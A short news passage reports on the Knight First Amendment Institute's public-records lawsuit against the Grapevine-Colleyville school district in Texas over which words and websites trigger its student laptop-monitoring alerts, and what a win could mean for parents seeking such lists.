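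The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, has sued for records about monitoring in the Grapevine-Colleyville school district in Texas. The software there checks what pupils type on school laptops, not what they say aloud. The institute wants to know which words and websites trigger alerts, but the district says that disclosing them would endanger its network security. The suit doesn't ask a court to stop the monitoring or to decide whether it is constitutional.

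If the institute wins, parents in Texas would have a useful precedent for requesting the list of words that a ceiling sensor is set to detect, although a district might claim a different exemption for building security. Such lists would be worth seeing because, according to the institute, records from other schools showed that software had flagged pupils for visiting pages with the text of Genesis and *Romeo and Juliet*.
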